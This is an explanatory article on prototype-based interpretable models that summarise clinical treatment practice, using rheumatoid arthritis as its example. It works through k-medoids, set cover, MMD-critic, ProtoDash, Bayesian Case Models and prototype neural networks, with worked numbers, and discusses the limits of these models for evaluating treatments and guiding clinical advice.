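# Prototype patients: interpretable models that describe treatment practice through representative cases, and their limits for clinical guidance

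## Prototype patients, treatment policies and practice variation

A prototype patient is a real patient from a set of medical records who represents many similar patients in a computer model. Some models make predictions by comparing each new patient with a small number of these prototypes, perhaps ten, and a clinician can open the prototypes' records to see what the comparison is based on. Researchers built the first neural networks of this kind to sort images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of birds. A few have since applied them to treatment. These models estimate which treatment clinicians will choose for a patient, and the prototypes give a short summary of how a hospital or a whole specialty treats its patients.

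### Reasoning from past cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem with the known solutions of similar past problems. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain a model's output by showing examples, describes it as a cycle: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse what was learned from it, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the new experience. A rheumatologist goes through most of this cycle when remembering a similar patient from last spring and prescribing the same drug at a lower dose because the new patient's kidneys are weaker.

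The simplest program that works this way is a nearest-neighbour method. For each new patient, it searches all the records for the few most similar patients and predicts the treatment that most of them received. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of open problems in the field, notes that this search can be slow and that the closest neighbours may represent their group poorly. A prototype model compares every new patient with the same small set of cases, chosen in advance by an algorithm that varies between methods. Someone can read the whole set in an afternoon, and ten well-chosen prototypes can describe the clinic as a whole rather than a single patient.

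A prototype also differs from a cluster average. The mean of a group of similar patients may describe a patient who never existed. If one person took methotrexate and then a biologic drug, and another took them in the opposite order, averaging the two does not give a course of treatment that anybody followed. An invented typical patient, like a textbook vignette, avoids this problem only if its details are right. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, accept synthetic prototypes whose values lie in plausible ranges, but see a benefit in real patients because a program can then display an actual medical record. Poché and colleagues make a more general case for real examples, arguing that a case from the data is plausible by definition, while programs that generate complex examples often produce unrealistic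 ones.

Some models calculate their predictions from the patient's similarity to each prototype, so deleting a prototype can change the answer. Developers can also train an opaque model and afterwards attach similar cases to each of its outputs. Deleting those cases would not change the prediction, because the model did not use them. Poché and colleagues note that most methods for selecting prototypes ignore the predictive model and simply give an overview of the data. Bektaş and Gönen warn that explanations attached afterwards are approximations and can mislead, which is the main reason to prefer models with built-in prototypes. Even these models are not fully transparent, since a neural network still determines what counts as similar. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), which introduced these networks, claims only that a reader can partly trace how the model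 classified a new case.

### Histories and policies in rheumatoid arthritis

Rheumatoid arthritis is an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints, usually for life. Rheumatologists treat it with drugs that slow the disease itself, usually starting with methotrexate. TNF inhibitors are biologic drugs that block tumour necrosis factor, a protein that drives inflammation, and JAK inhibitors are small molecules that interrupt signalling inside cells. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) follows a fictitious patient through five visits. The disease activity score in the table is the clinical disease activity index, where higher numbers mean more active disease.

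| Age at visit | Disease activity | Cancer noted at visit | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 4.7 | no | TNF inhibitor |
| 66 | 10.5 | yes | methotrexate |
| 67 | 7.2 | yes | methotrexate |
| 68 | 8.4 | no | methotrexate and TNF inhibitor |
| 69 | 9.1 | no | not yet decided |

The *patient history* at the fifth visit is everything in the table, written H₅ = (X₁, A₁, X₂, A₂, X₃, A₃, X₄, A₄, X₅), where each X is what the clinician knew at a visit and each A is the treatment that followed.

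The *behaviour policy*, p(a | h), is the probability in the records of each possible treatment given such a history. For this patient it might be 0.5 for a JAK inhibitor, 0.4 for staying on the present drugs and 0.1 for something else (the numbers are invented). Matsson's (2025) doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, defines it as the treatment patterns in the records, averaged over clinicians and patients, so no single clinician need follow it. The probability of 0.5 could arise because half of all rheumatologists always prescribe the JAK inhibitor in this situation and the other half never do. It could also arise because every rheumatologist prescribes it to half of such patients, perhaps those who dislike injections.

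A *target policy* is a proposed rule for choosing treatment, to be compared with the behaviour policy. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, liken it to new clinical guidelines. Real guidelines are often looser than such a rule. The current European guidance, *EULAR recommendations for the management of rheumatoid arthritis* (Smolen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), recommends starting with methotrexate and adding a biologic if the patient has not responded well enough after three to six months. Doctors may consider a JAK inhibitor instead of the biologic after weighing its risks, which include heart attacks, cancer and blood clots. If the first biologic fails, they may choose any other biologic, or a JAK inhibitor with the same caution.

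For a new patient this comes close to a complete rule. For the 69-year-old it leaves several drugs open, and a target policy has to choose one or assign a probability to each. One possible policy is to switch to a JAK inhibitor after a TNF inhibitor with methotrexate has failed, unless the patient has ever had cancer, in which case the policy is to use another type of biologic. Under this policy the 69-year-old gets the other biologic. A model that used only the last row of the table would miss the cancer and choose the JAK inhibitor, so policies take the patient's history as input, not just the latest visit.

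Treatment guidelines also change while the records accumulate. EULAR's 2022 version addressed the heart and cancer risks of JAK inhibitors. According to the press release *2025 Update for Rheumatoid Arthritis* (EULAR, 2026), the latest version no longer sorts patients by risk factors for a poor outcome after the first treatment fails. A behaviour policy estimated from ten years of records averages over these changes too.

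### When treatment differs between similar patients

Some of the variation in a behaviour policy comes from differences between patients. The 69-year-old's cancer is a good reason to treat that person differently from a patient whose joints are in the same condition. The rest is *practice variation*, meaning differences in treatment between similar patients that their condition does not explain. The American physician John Wennberg called variation unwarranted when neither the patients' condition nor their preferences explain it. *What is quality in long covid care?* repeats his definition.

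John Wennberg's first study, with Alan Gittelsohn in 1973, divided Vermont into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents mostly used. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of the research programme that followed, recount that the investigators expected to find people going without care. They found large differences between areas in admissions, surgery and spending, which did not seem to match what people needed. Doctors' uncertainty about when to use a service explained the differences better. Later work in Maine showed that surgeons held two theories about operating on an enlarged prostate. Some favoured early surgery to prevent trouble, while others favoured surgery only to relieve symptoms. Both theories are defensible, and a patient's treatment depended partly on which one the local surgeons held.

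In rheumatoid arthritis, too, habit can influence which drug a patient gets, because Smolen and colleagues report that the targeted drugs work about equally well at group level and that no refined predictor exists of which individual will respond to which drug. *Association of Patient, Prescriber, and Region With the Initiation of First Prescription* (Tatangelo, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2019) followed 17,672 people in Ontario who developed the disease at 67 or older and had identical public insurance. Only 719 of them, or 4.1%, received a biologic during the study. After adjustment for age, sex and calendar year, differences between prescribers accounted for 74% of the variance in how long patients waited between their first conventional drug and their first biologic. The study's variables did not include a measure of disease activity like the one in the table above, so part of that figure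 may reflect sicker patients being concentrated in particular practices, but it is still very large. A behaviour policy estimated from these records would give most patients a small probability of a biologic, which would match practice across the province but not the practice of some prescribers.

Eliminating all variation would be a mistake. *The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation* repeats a useful rule of thumb, which is to keep the variation across patients and limit the variation across clinicians. The two are hard to tell apart. *From data to practice change* observes that published atlases of variation rarely examine whether differences between regions reflect differences in need, and leave that judgement to the reader. Agreement between doctors does not prove that care is good either, because a region where every doctor prescribed the same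 wrong drug would show no practice variation. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* therefore separates comparison between providers from comparison with a standard of care.

### What a model of practice is for

Matsson and colleagues list three uses for a model of the behaviour policy, which they call explanation, implementation and evaluation.

Explanation means describing current care so that people can understand it, question it and perhaps write better guidelines. Ideally, a reader can understand the whole model, because the model itself is the result.

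Implementation means using the model to support decisions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper from the same thesis, proposes grouping similar patients, finding the treatment that clinicians choose most often in each group, and recommending it. The paper groups patients with decision trees, but the method also allows other interpretable models. The recommendations draw on the experience of many clinicians and would reduce variation between them. In the invented example above, a 0.5 preference for the JAK inhibitor would become a recommendation for everyone with that history, which would be good advice only if the most common choice is a good one. A clinician who receives such advice may need to understand only the prediction for the current patient.

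Off-policy evaluation uses existing records, rather than a trial, to estimate how patients would have fared under a target policy. The usual technique gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the target policy's choice, and calculates those weights from the behaviour policy's probabilities. It also needs overlap, meaning that clinicians sometimes gave similar patients the treatment the target policy would choose. Otherwise the records contain no outcomes to learn from.

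A description of treatment practice can be useful even if its probabilities are rough, but an evaluation based on rough probabilities can be badly wrong. Giving advice requires some reason to think that the common treatment helps. It is still unclear which of these three uses a handful of representative patients can serve.

### The case for prototypes, and the main worry

Clinicians learn and communicate through cases. Bektaş and Gönen observe that they often recall typical patients when making a judgement, and Matsson and Johansson compare a prototype model to a physician who treats a new patient in the light of earlier ones. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) adds that explanations by example are easy to communicate between clinicians and patients. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples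 more convincing than other explanations. These studies give limited support for explaining by example, because a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

The better argument is that clinicians can check a real record. A rheumatologist can spot a problem in a patient's history more readily than in a table of network weights, where mistakes are not visible. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a hypothetical model for reading mammograms that has learned a prototype consisting of text left on the image, such as a patient number. A radiologist would spot this at once, but might never spot it in an opaque model with the same accuracy. Such checks matter even more for treatment policies. Matsson and Johansson point out that when the behaviour policy is unknown, the extent of overlap is also unknown, so the quality of an evaluation inevitably depends on an expert's judgement.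 A few patient histories give the expert something to judge in a form that any clinician can read.

A clinician may still misunderstand why the model matched two patients. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects, where a person may assume that the model matched them by colour when it used shape. Similarly, if a rheumatologist's patient and the prototype are both 69 and have both had cancer, the rheumatologist may think the cancer explains the match when the model used the order in which they received their drugs.

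The main worry is that a prototype's record shows only what one clinician did for one person. If the 69-year-old became a prototype after starting a JAK inhibitor, the record would not show whether nine in ten similar patients did the same or two in ten. The model can print its estimated probabilities beside the case, but those come from fitting all the records, so inspecting the prototype cannot confirm them.

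The record is also a poor guide to how well the treatment worked. The patient may have improved, but nobody observed what would have happened on another drug. Adding more patients does not solve this problem by itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a health outcomes study in which patients with asthma did better than patients without it, probably because doctors knew they were at higher risk and gave them better care. Taken at face value, those records would suggest that asthma protects people. A drug that rheumatologists reserve for their healthier patients would look good in the records for a similar reason.

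## Choosing representative patients from a set of records

The simplest way to obtain prototype patients is to let an algorithm pick them from existing records. The algorithm needs a distance, which is a number for how different two patients are, and a definition of a good set of prototypes. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and a small example can show how they differ. Suppose a clinic has eight patients with severity scores of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, and the distance between two patients is the difference between their scores. Three patients are mildly ill, four are moderately ill and one is much sicker than the rest.

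### Central patients: k-medoids

The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. *K-Models* (2026), a paper on clustering antibody data, contrasts it with the group average that the better-known k-means method uses. In the example, the five sickest patients have an average score of 15.2, which is higher than four of their scores and matches none of them. Their medoid is the patient with a score of 12. Medoids also work with any measure of dissimilarity, including one that compares two sequences of drugs.

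K-medoids looks for the set M of K patients that makes this total as small as possible:

total distance = Σᵢ min d(i, m), where the minimum runs over the medoids m in M

The goal is to choose medoids that minimize the total distance from each patient to the nearest medoid. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose ten patients from 5,000, too many to check. *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is both fast and always exact. It describes the usual shortcut, Partitioning Around Medoids, which starts from a reasonable set, replaces one medoid with another patient whenever this lowers the total, and stops when no such swap helps.

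If PAM starts with the patients at 3 and 13 as medoids, the total distance is 26. Swapping 13 for 12 lowers it to 25, and then swapping 3 for 2 lowers it to 24, after which no swap helps. The patient at 30 is 18 away from the nearest medoid and accounts for three quarters of the total. Making that patient a medoid would still be worse, because the best pair that includes that patient has a total distance of 30.

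A visitor who saw only the patients at 2 and 12 would have a fair picture of seven patients but would not know that the clinic also treats someone far sicker, or that one medoid stands for three patients and the other for five.

*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) uses medoids from real heart recordings, chosen separately for each diagnosis, so that a clinician can check the record behind an explanation. Its distance measure stretches and compresses time to align heartbeats of different speeds. The program discards every recording with more than one diagnosis before choosing prototypes, which makes the prototypes cleaner but leaves none for patients with more than one heart condition.

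### Covering each class: set cover

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, look for typical members of known classes. In treatment records, the class could be the drug that the patient received. Each prototype covers every patient within a fixed radius, and the method minimises the sum of three quantities:

(patients whom no prototype of their own class covers) + (times a prototype covers a patient of another class) + λ × (number of prototypes)

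Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so that the number of prototypes matters only when sets of prototypes are otherwise tied. They prefer a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the prototype that improves the sum most and stops when no addition improves it.

Suppose the radius is 2.5, the patients at 1, 2, 3 and 10 received methotrexate, and the patients at 11, 12, 13 and 30 received a biologic. Each of the three mild patients, at 1, 2 and 3, covers all three, so they tie as the methotrexate prototype because the method counts covered patients and ignores how central the prototype is. For the biologic, it chooses the patient at 13 over the patient at 12, who would also cover the methotrexate patient at 10. The patient at 30 covers nobody else but still becomes a prototype, since covering one more patient improves the score by 1 and adding a prototype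 worsens it by only 1/8.

The patient at 10 has no methotrexate prototype, because any prototype close enough to cover that patient would also cover at least two patients on the biologic. The method therefore omits the one patient whose treatment differed from that of similar patients, which is a serious problem for anyone studying practice variation.

Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The most accurate version kept only 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1 but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because people write 1 in much the same way. The number of prototypes in a class therefore reflects its variety more than its size. This version misclassified 2.49% of new images, against 3.09% for a nearest-neighbour search through all the images, but it needed 3,372 prototypes, and each one after the first 458 covered only itself. A list of 458 would suit a human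 reader, but the extra prototypes still improved accuracy.

### Matching the whole clinic: MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also shows criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly.

MMD-critic first turns distances into similarities with a function called a kernel. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, at a speed that depends on its width. With a width of 5, patients one point apart have a similarity of 0.98, and patients ten points apart 0.14. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then measures how far the prototypes' distribution is from everyone's:

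MMD² = (average similarity among all patients) − 2 × (average similarity between patients and prototypes) + (average similarity among prototypes)

The middle term favours prototypes from crowded regions, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. For the patients at 2 and 12, the sum is 0.46 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.57 = 0.03, the lowest value for any pair.

MMD-critic would not find that pair, because its search is greedy. It starts with the patient at 10, who is most similar to everyone on average, then adds the patient at 1 and ends with an MMD² of 0.06. For some kernels, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score on the quantity it maximises. Kim and colleagues state in their slides that this holds when the similarities between different patients are small next to each patient's similarity of 1 with themself. Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software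 implementation, recommends the Gaussian kernel for this reason, but a Gaussian kernel wide enough to group these eight patients does not meet the condition.

To choose criticisms, MMD-critic calculates the *witness value* of each patient:

witness value = (average similarity to all patients) − (average similarity to the prototypes)

The method for choosing criticisms favours patients whose witness values are large in absolute terms, and an added term discourages criticisms that are too alike. Users can apply the same calculation to prototypes from another method, such as the medoids at 2 and 12. The patient at 30 resembles nobody else, so this patient's average similarity to everyone in the clinic is 0.125 and their average similarity to the prototypes is almost zero. The difference is the largest witness value in the clinic. Showing 2 and 12 as prototypes and 30 as a criticism would correct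 the visitor's false impression.

This result depends on the kernel width, however. The patient at 1 has a witness value of −0.112, because half the prototypes are mild cases but only three eighths of the patients are. With a kernel width of 2, that value becomes −0.130, and the patient at 1 replaces the patient at 30 as the first criticism. The absolute value does not distinguish patients whom the prototypes neglect from patients whom they over-represent, since only positive values indicate neglect.

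### Adding weights: ProtoDash

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) keeps the MMD measure but gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. It first picks the patient with the highest average similarity to everyone and calculates the best weight for that patient. It then takes each remaining patient's average similarity, subtracts the part that the weighted prototypes already account for, and picks the patient with the largest remainder. After each pick it recalculates all the weights. It stops at a chosen number of prototypes, or when another one would add little. A slower version, which recalculates the weights for every candidate before choosing one, performed about equally well in the paper's experiments.

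With a kernel width of 5, ProtoDash picks the patients at 10, 1 and 30, in that order, and gives them weights of 0.51, 0.32 and 0.13. Multiplied by eight, the number of patients, these weights come to about 4.1, 2.6 and 1.0, close to the true group sizes of four, three and one.

Medoids do not provide this information. If the clinic had 30 mild patients instead of three, with ten at each score, the two medoids would still be the patients at 2 and 12, but the weights ProtoDash's formula would assign them would change from 0.39 and 0.49 to 0.85 and 0.12. A clinic that uses medoids can report the number of patients nearest to each one, but that count would include the patient at 30 among the moderate cases. ProtoDash's weights also need careful interpretation because they depend on the kernel width and need not add up to 1.

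With three prototypes, the four methods choose different patients:

| Method | What "representative" means | Prototypes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | central among the nearest patients | 2, 30, and 11 or 12 (tied) | how many patients each stands for |
| Set cover | close to many patients on the same drug | 13, 30, and 1, 2 or 3 (tied) | the patient at 10, whose drug differs from the neighbours' |
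| MMD-critic | jointly distributed like the whole clinic | 1, 10, 13 | the patient at 30, except as a criticism |
| ProtoDash | jointly distributed like the whole clinic, after weighting | 1, 10, 30 | which drug each patient received |

MMD-critic does not select the patient at 30 because it gives every prototype equal weight, so one unusual person would represent a third of the clinic. ProtoDash can include the same person with a weight of about one eighth.

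ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one set of records to represent another, such as the patients at one hospital who best represent those at a second. Gurumoorthy and colleagues applied it to 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, choosing ten prototypes from each and ranking the questionnaires by how well their prototypes represented the others. This ranking agreed better with a public health expert's list than the rankings from rival methods did. They also report that early childhood affects income, on the grounds that prototypes from the early childhood questionnaire best represented the income data. But the method measures resemblance, which cannot show that one thing affects another.

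### Prototypes with defining features: the Bayesian Case Model

The methods so far treat every variable in the distance measure as equally relevant to every group. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) lets each group have its own defining features. It models statistically how the records could have arisen, giving each group one real patient as its prototype and a set of features that matter for that group. Other members usually share the prototype's values on those features and vary freely on the rest. Fitting the model means searching for the prototypes, features and group memberships that make the actual records probable.

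In one of the paper's examples, the prototype's value on a defining feature gets a weight of 51 and every other value a weight of 1. If the feature is a patient's last drug and there are three possible drugs, members of the group share the prototype's drug about 96% of the time. If the last drug is not a defining feature, each drug has a probability of one third on average.

A prototype could be a 69-year-old whose defining features are listed as an earlier cancer and a failed TNF inhibitor, so a rheumatologist would not have to guess whether age explained the match. "Representative" here means typical of a group on the features that define it, so the display shows little about how members differ on other features. Users must set the number of groups in advance, and the standard version of the method works with categories, so they must sort laboratory values into bins. A patient can also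 match one prototype on some features and another prototype on others, which makes it harder to say how many patients each prototype represents.

To test whether people could understand the groups, the researchers asked 24 participants to assign recipes, shown only as ingredients, to the right group. They described each group with either a prototype recipe or a list of its top ingredients from a standard topic model. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with lists, and took about as long either way. This is good evidence for showing a whole case rather than a list of common features. The experiment did not test the model's main addition, because the display left out the defining features. The result also may not hold for medical records, which are far less familiar to most people than recipes.

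*Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) compared the Bayesian Case Model with a newer case-based method on predicting health outcomes, and the newer method generally did better. The comparison used at most 12 prototypes for the Bayesian Case Model because it performed poorly with more. *Bayesian Patchworks* also notes that the prototypes can change while the model is being fitted, which makes a patient's average membership across them hard to interpret.

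### Choices that decide the result

*Number of prototypes.* In the example, the smallest possible total distance with one, two, three and four medoids is 50, 24, 6 and 4. The total falls little after three medoids, which suggests using three prototypes, and the third is the patient at 30. Studies of patient records often use the silhouette score instead, which compares how close patients are to their own group and to the nearest other group. *TASC*, a method for clustering health record histories, and *A clustering-based approach to characterize autonomy profiles among multiple sclerosis patients* both use it with k-medoids. Neither rule accounts for how many records a clinician has time to read.

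The units of each variable can change which patients count as similar. Consider a 60-year-old with a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1 milligram per decilitre. One other patient is ten years older with the same creatinine, and another is the same age with twice the creatinine. In these units, the patient with higher creatinine is closer, at a distance of 1 against 10. In micromoles per litre, the unit that many European laboratories use, the creatinine difference is 88, so the older patient is closer. Analysts usually avoid this by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, but that can exaggerate rare conditions. A diagnosis present in 1% of patients has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the difference between having it and not having it counts as much as an age gap of ten standard deviations.

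A fixed distance also does not reflect which variables matter for treatment. *Alike Parts* (2026) adds a term to the k-medoids total that favours prototypes for which different variables were important. *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (Rana, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using outcomes to shape the prototypes. The prototypes were trained on the first health check-ups of 92,174 people in Japan, so that people would lie closer to prototypes with their own diagnosis status than to others. The resulting risk scores ranked patients better than a standard survival model for 12 of 17 diseases. Prototypes that move during training need not be real patients, which is also a problem with neural networks.

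Most distance measures are undefined when either patient is missing a test result. Dropping incomplete records can remove many people. *Laboratory-derived inflammatory–nutritional exploratory phenogroups and their associations with functional limitation*, a heart failure study, had complete records for 1,455 of 1,588 patients and repeated the clustering with the gaps filled in 30 different ways. Filling gaps keeps every patient, but a prototype with filled-in values is not entirely a real record. The display should mark those values, since clinicians may otherwise mistake an estimate for a measurement.

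K-medoids can leave rare groups without a prototype. Suppose five patients with an unusual condition lie 20 points from the nearest medoid. Giving them their own prototype would reduce the total distance by about 100. If a second prototype for 1,000 common patients brought each of them half a point closer, it would reduce the total by 500, so k-medoids would give the extra prototype to the common group. Adding more records with the same mix of patients does not help, since both reductions grow in proportion. Criticisms help only if the display has room for enough of them. Set cover can give each isolated patient a prototype, but in a large hospital the list would soon be too long to read.

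### Whether the same patients come up again

A prototype is a weak summary if a slightly different set of records would have produced a different one. Researchers test this by removing or resampling some records and running the method again. Most studies of patients check whether the same groups reappear. *A reproducible symptom-based computational phenotyping framework for longitudinal fibromyalgia analysis* did this 100 times and measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patients two groups share by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.83 for the most stable group and 0.71 for the least stable, which had milder symptoms.

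Small groups tend to be less stable. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) found five types among 4,788 survey respondents, but the model averaged four types over 20 resamples because it sometimes merged the two smallest. It still assigned respondents to their types with an average probability of 0.97. A model can therefore assign a person to a group with high probability even when that group would not appear in another sample.

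The choice of method also affects which groups emerge. *Recovery Patterns*, a study of physical function after abdominal surgery, found three patterns that appeared consistently across trials or statistical techniques, and two that appeared only with k-medoids. But the k-medoids groups were more stable as the number of groups increased, while one group from the other technique disappeared and then reappeared.

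These tests measure whether patients stay grouped together, but a stable group can still change its representative. Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, compared the selected cases themselves on 15 datasets, including breast cancer and diabetes data. They ran eight selection methods on ten overlapping training sets, any two of which shared about 89% of their records. The average Jaccard index between selections ranged from 0.06 to 0.23. For selections of equal size, this means between one in nine and just over one in three of the chosen cases were the same. A method that, like MMD-critic, tries to match the whole distribution scored 0.08. Most of the other methods aim to train a good classifier with fewer cases, and k-medoids was not tested, so the figures may not carry over to a list of ten patients. But they are low enough that anyone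 presenting such a list should run the same test.

Some of this turnover is harmless. Without the patient at 30, the patients at 11 and 12 would tie as the medoid of the moderate group, and either would describe its severity well. But if one had received methotrexate and the other a biologic, the choice between them would determine which treatment the display seems to recommend for all four.

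## Networks that learn their prototypes while learning to predict

K-medoids, set cover and MMD-critic all need someone to choose a distance measure, and a poor choice leads to poor prototypes. A prototype network learns its distance measure from the patient records. During training, it adjusts this measure and the positions and weights of the prototypes to improve its predictions.

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which adapts the image network from *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* to sequences such as sentences and heartbeats. Matsson and Johansson then used the same design to estimate the behaviour policy, so their network outputs a probability for each treatment. The details differ, but each of these networks makes a prediction in three steps.

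### From a history to a probability

The *encoder* is a neural network that turns a patient's history into a fixed-length list of numbers. In the image version, it reduces the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 40 numbers. Patient histories vary in length, so the treatment model, like ProSeNet, can use a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one event at a time and updates a running summary after each. The summary after the last event is the encoding. A patient with two visits and a patient with five therefore get lists of the same length, which the network can compare.

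The *prototype layer* stores the prototypes as lists of that same length and calculates the distance d between the patient's encoding and each of them. It then converts each distance into a *similarity score*:

s = exp(−d²)

This is the Gaussian kernel from MMD-critic, so identical encodings score 1 and distant ones score close to 0. Its width needs no tuning, because the encoder can spread patients out or draw them together until the fixed width suits the data. The image network used the squared distance directly, which is harder to interpret because it has no upper limit and grows as cases become less alike.

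Finally, the *output layer* multiplies the similarities by weights, adds them up for each treatment, and converts the totals into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

total(a) = cₐ + Σⱼ Bₐⱼ sⱼ

p(a | h) = exp(total(a)) / Σ_b exp(total(b))

Here Bₐⱼ is the weight of prototype j for treatment a, and cₐ is a constant that is the same for every patient.

Suppose a clinician must decide whether to give a drug, and the new patient's encoding is at distances of 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0 from prototypes A, B and C. The model uses only the two most similar prototypes, and the constants are zero.

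| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for giving the drug | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.91 | 2 | 1.83 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.37 | −1 | −0.37 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.02 | not used | 0 |

The total for giving the drug is 1.46, and the total for withholding it is 0. The probability of giving it is therefore exp(1.46) / (exp(1.46) + 1), or about 0.81. With prototype A alone, the probability would have been 0.86, but the patient's partial resemblance to B lowers it. Leaving out C hardly matters, since even a weight of 2 on C would have changed the probability by less than 0.01.

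Matsson and Johansson explain that a positive weight makes a treatment more probable for patients close to the prototype, and a negative weight makes it less probable. Strictly, the effect depends on how the weight compares with the prototype's other weights. For example, suppose that a prototype has weights of 3 for a JAK inhibitor, 1 for a TNF inhibitor and 0 for anything else, and that the constants are zero. For a patient far from all the prototypes, each option has a probability of one third. For a patient identical to this prototype and far from the others, the TNF inhibitor's probability falls to 0.11 despite its positive weight, because the JAK inhibitor's larger weight raises that drug's probability to 0.84.

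Ming and Qu allow no negative weights, so each prototype can only add support for an outcome. This makes explanations easier to follow. It does not make the model less flexible when a softmax produces the probabilities, because adding the same number to all of one prototype's weights leaves every probability unchanged. In the worked example, a weight of 1 for withholding the drug would have the same effect as −1 for giving it.

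The constants matter most for unusual patients. If a patient is far from every prototype, all the similarities are close to zero and the model returns nearly the same default probabilities as for any other outlier. In the example, the default would be 0.5. A clinician who saw only the probability could wrongly conclude that similar patients received the drug half the time, so a display should always include the similarity scores.

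### What the training penalises

Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights together to make one sum, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × clustering + λ₃ × evidence

The prediction error is the average of −log p over the decisions in the records, where p is the probability the model gave to the treatment the patient received. If the patient in the example received the drug, the error is 0.21, and if not, it is 1.67. The other terms keep the prototypes usable as explanations, and the developer sets the λs to weight them.

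**Diversity** = Σ max(0, d_min − distance between two prototypes)², over all pairs of prototypes

This term discourages near-duplicate prototypes. Ming and Qu found that when they used more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes, training often produced several that were nearly the same. If d_min is 1, two prototypes that are 0.2 apart add 0.64 to the sum, two that are 0.9 apart add 0.01, and pairs more than 1 apart add nothing. The term also shortens explanations. If all the prototypes are at least 2 apart, a patient who is 0.3 from one must be at least 1.7 from every other, so no other similarity can exceed 0.06.

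**Clustering** = Σ (distance from a history to its nearest prototype)², over all histories

Without this term, the prototypes could all lie close together, far from most patients. The term resembles the k-medoids total, except that the encoder can also move the patients. Training therefore produces some of the grouping that the prototypes are meant to summarise, so a plot of encoded patients in neat clusters is weak evidence that a clinic has distinct types of patient.

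**Evidence** = Σ (distance from a prototype to its nearest history)², over all prototypes

The evidence term keeps each prototype near at least one real patient history. The clustering term does not ensure this, because a prototype can still drift into an empty region if every patient is closer to another prototype.

Not every dataset needs all of these terms. Ming and Qu switched off the clustering term when they classified proteins, but their accuracy on the same data was consistently lower without the diversity term. They also added a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero, so that each prototype supports only a few outcomes.

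### Replacing abstract points with real histories

Even with the evidence term, a prototype during training is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any real patient. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, uses "prototype" for real cases, group averages and learned lists of numbers, so a "prototype model" may have no real patients to show as examples.

The image network solves this with a decoder, a second network that turns a list of numbers back into a picture. An imperfect 7 is still recognisable as a 7. Ming and Qu point out that a decoded sequence may not be meaningful, and a clinician might not notice that a plausible course of treatment had never happened. They use projection instead. At regular intervals, training pauses and the program replaces each prototype with the encoding of the most similar real history. (Matsson and Johansson's paper prints this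 step as choosing the *least* similar history, a misprint that Matsson's thesis corrects.)

ProSeNet projects its prototypes onto real histories after every four passes through the data. Between projections the prototypes move away from the real histories again, so the displayed patients match the model exactly only if neither the encoder nor the prototypes are trained after the last projection. Each projection also shifts the prototypes and so changes the predictions. The evidence term keeps that shift small by keeping the prototypes close to real histories.

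In the treatment model, a prototype may be only part of a patient's course. The network predicts the decision at a particular visit from what the clinician knew at that visit, so a patient with five visits supplies five histories, and projection can choose any of them. For example, the fictitious rheumatoid arthritis patient from the table of five visits could become a prototype as a 66-year-old whose clinician has just noted cancer. The prototype would leave out what happened over the next three years. It would also leave out the methotrexate prescribed at that same visit, because that is the decision the network predicts. The prototype's weights need not agree with the treatment that this patient received.

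ProSeNet can also remove events from the middle of a sequence, looking for the shortened version whose encoding stays closest to the prototype. A sequence of 20 events has about a million subsequences, too many to try, so the program removes one event at a time and keeps the three best candidates at each stage. This reduced the average prototype from 20.1 words to 15.1 for restaurant reviews and from 274.5 amino acids to 130.7 for proteins, with no significant change in accuracy. Removing events would be risky for medical records, because a history with a visit removed describes care that no patient received, and a clinician could mistake the gap for a missed appointment. Matsson and Johansson shorten histories only from the end, so everything before the cut is intact.

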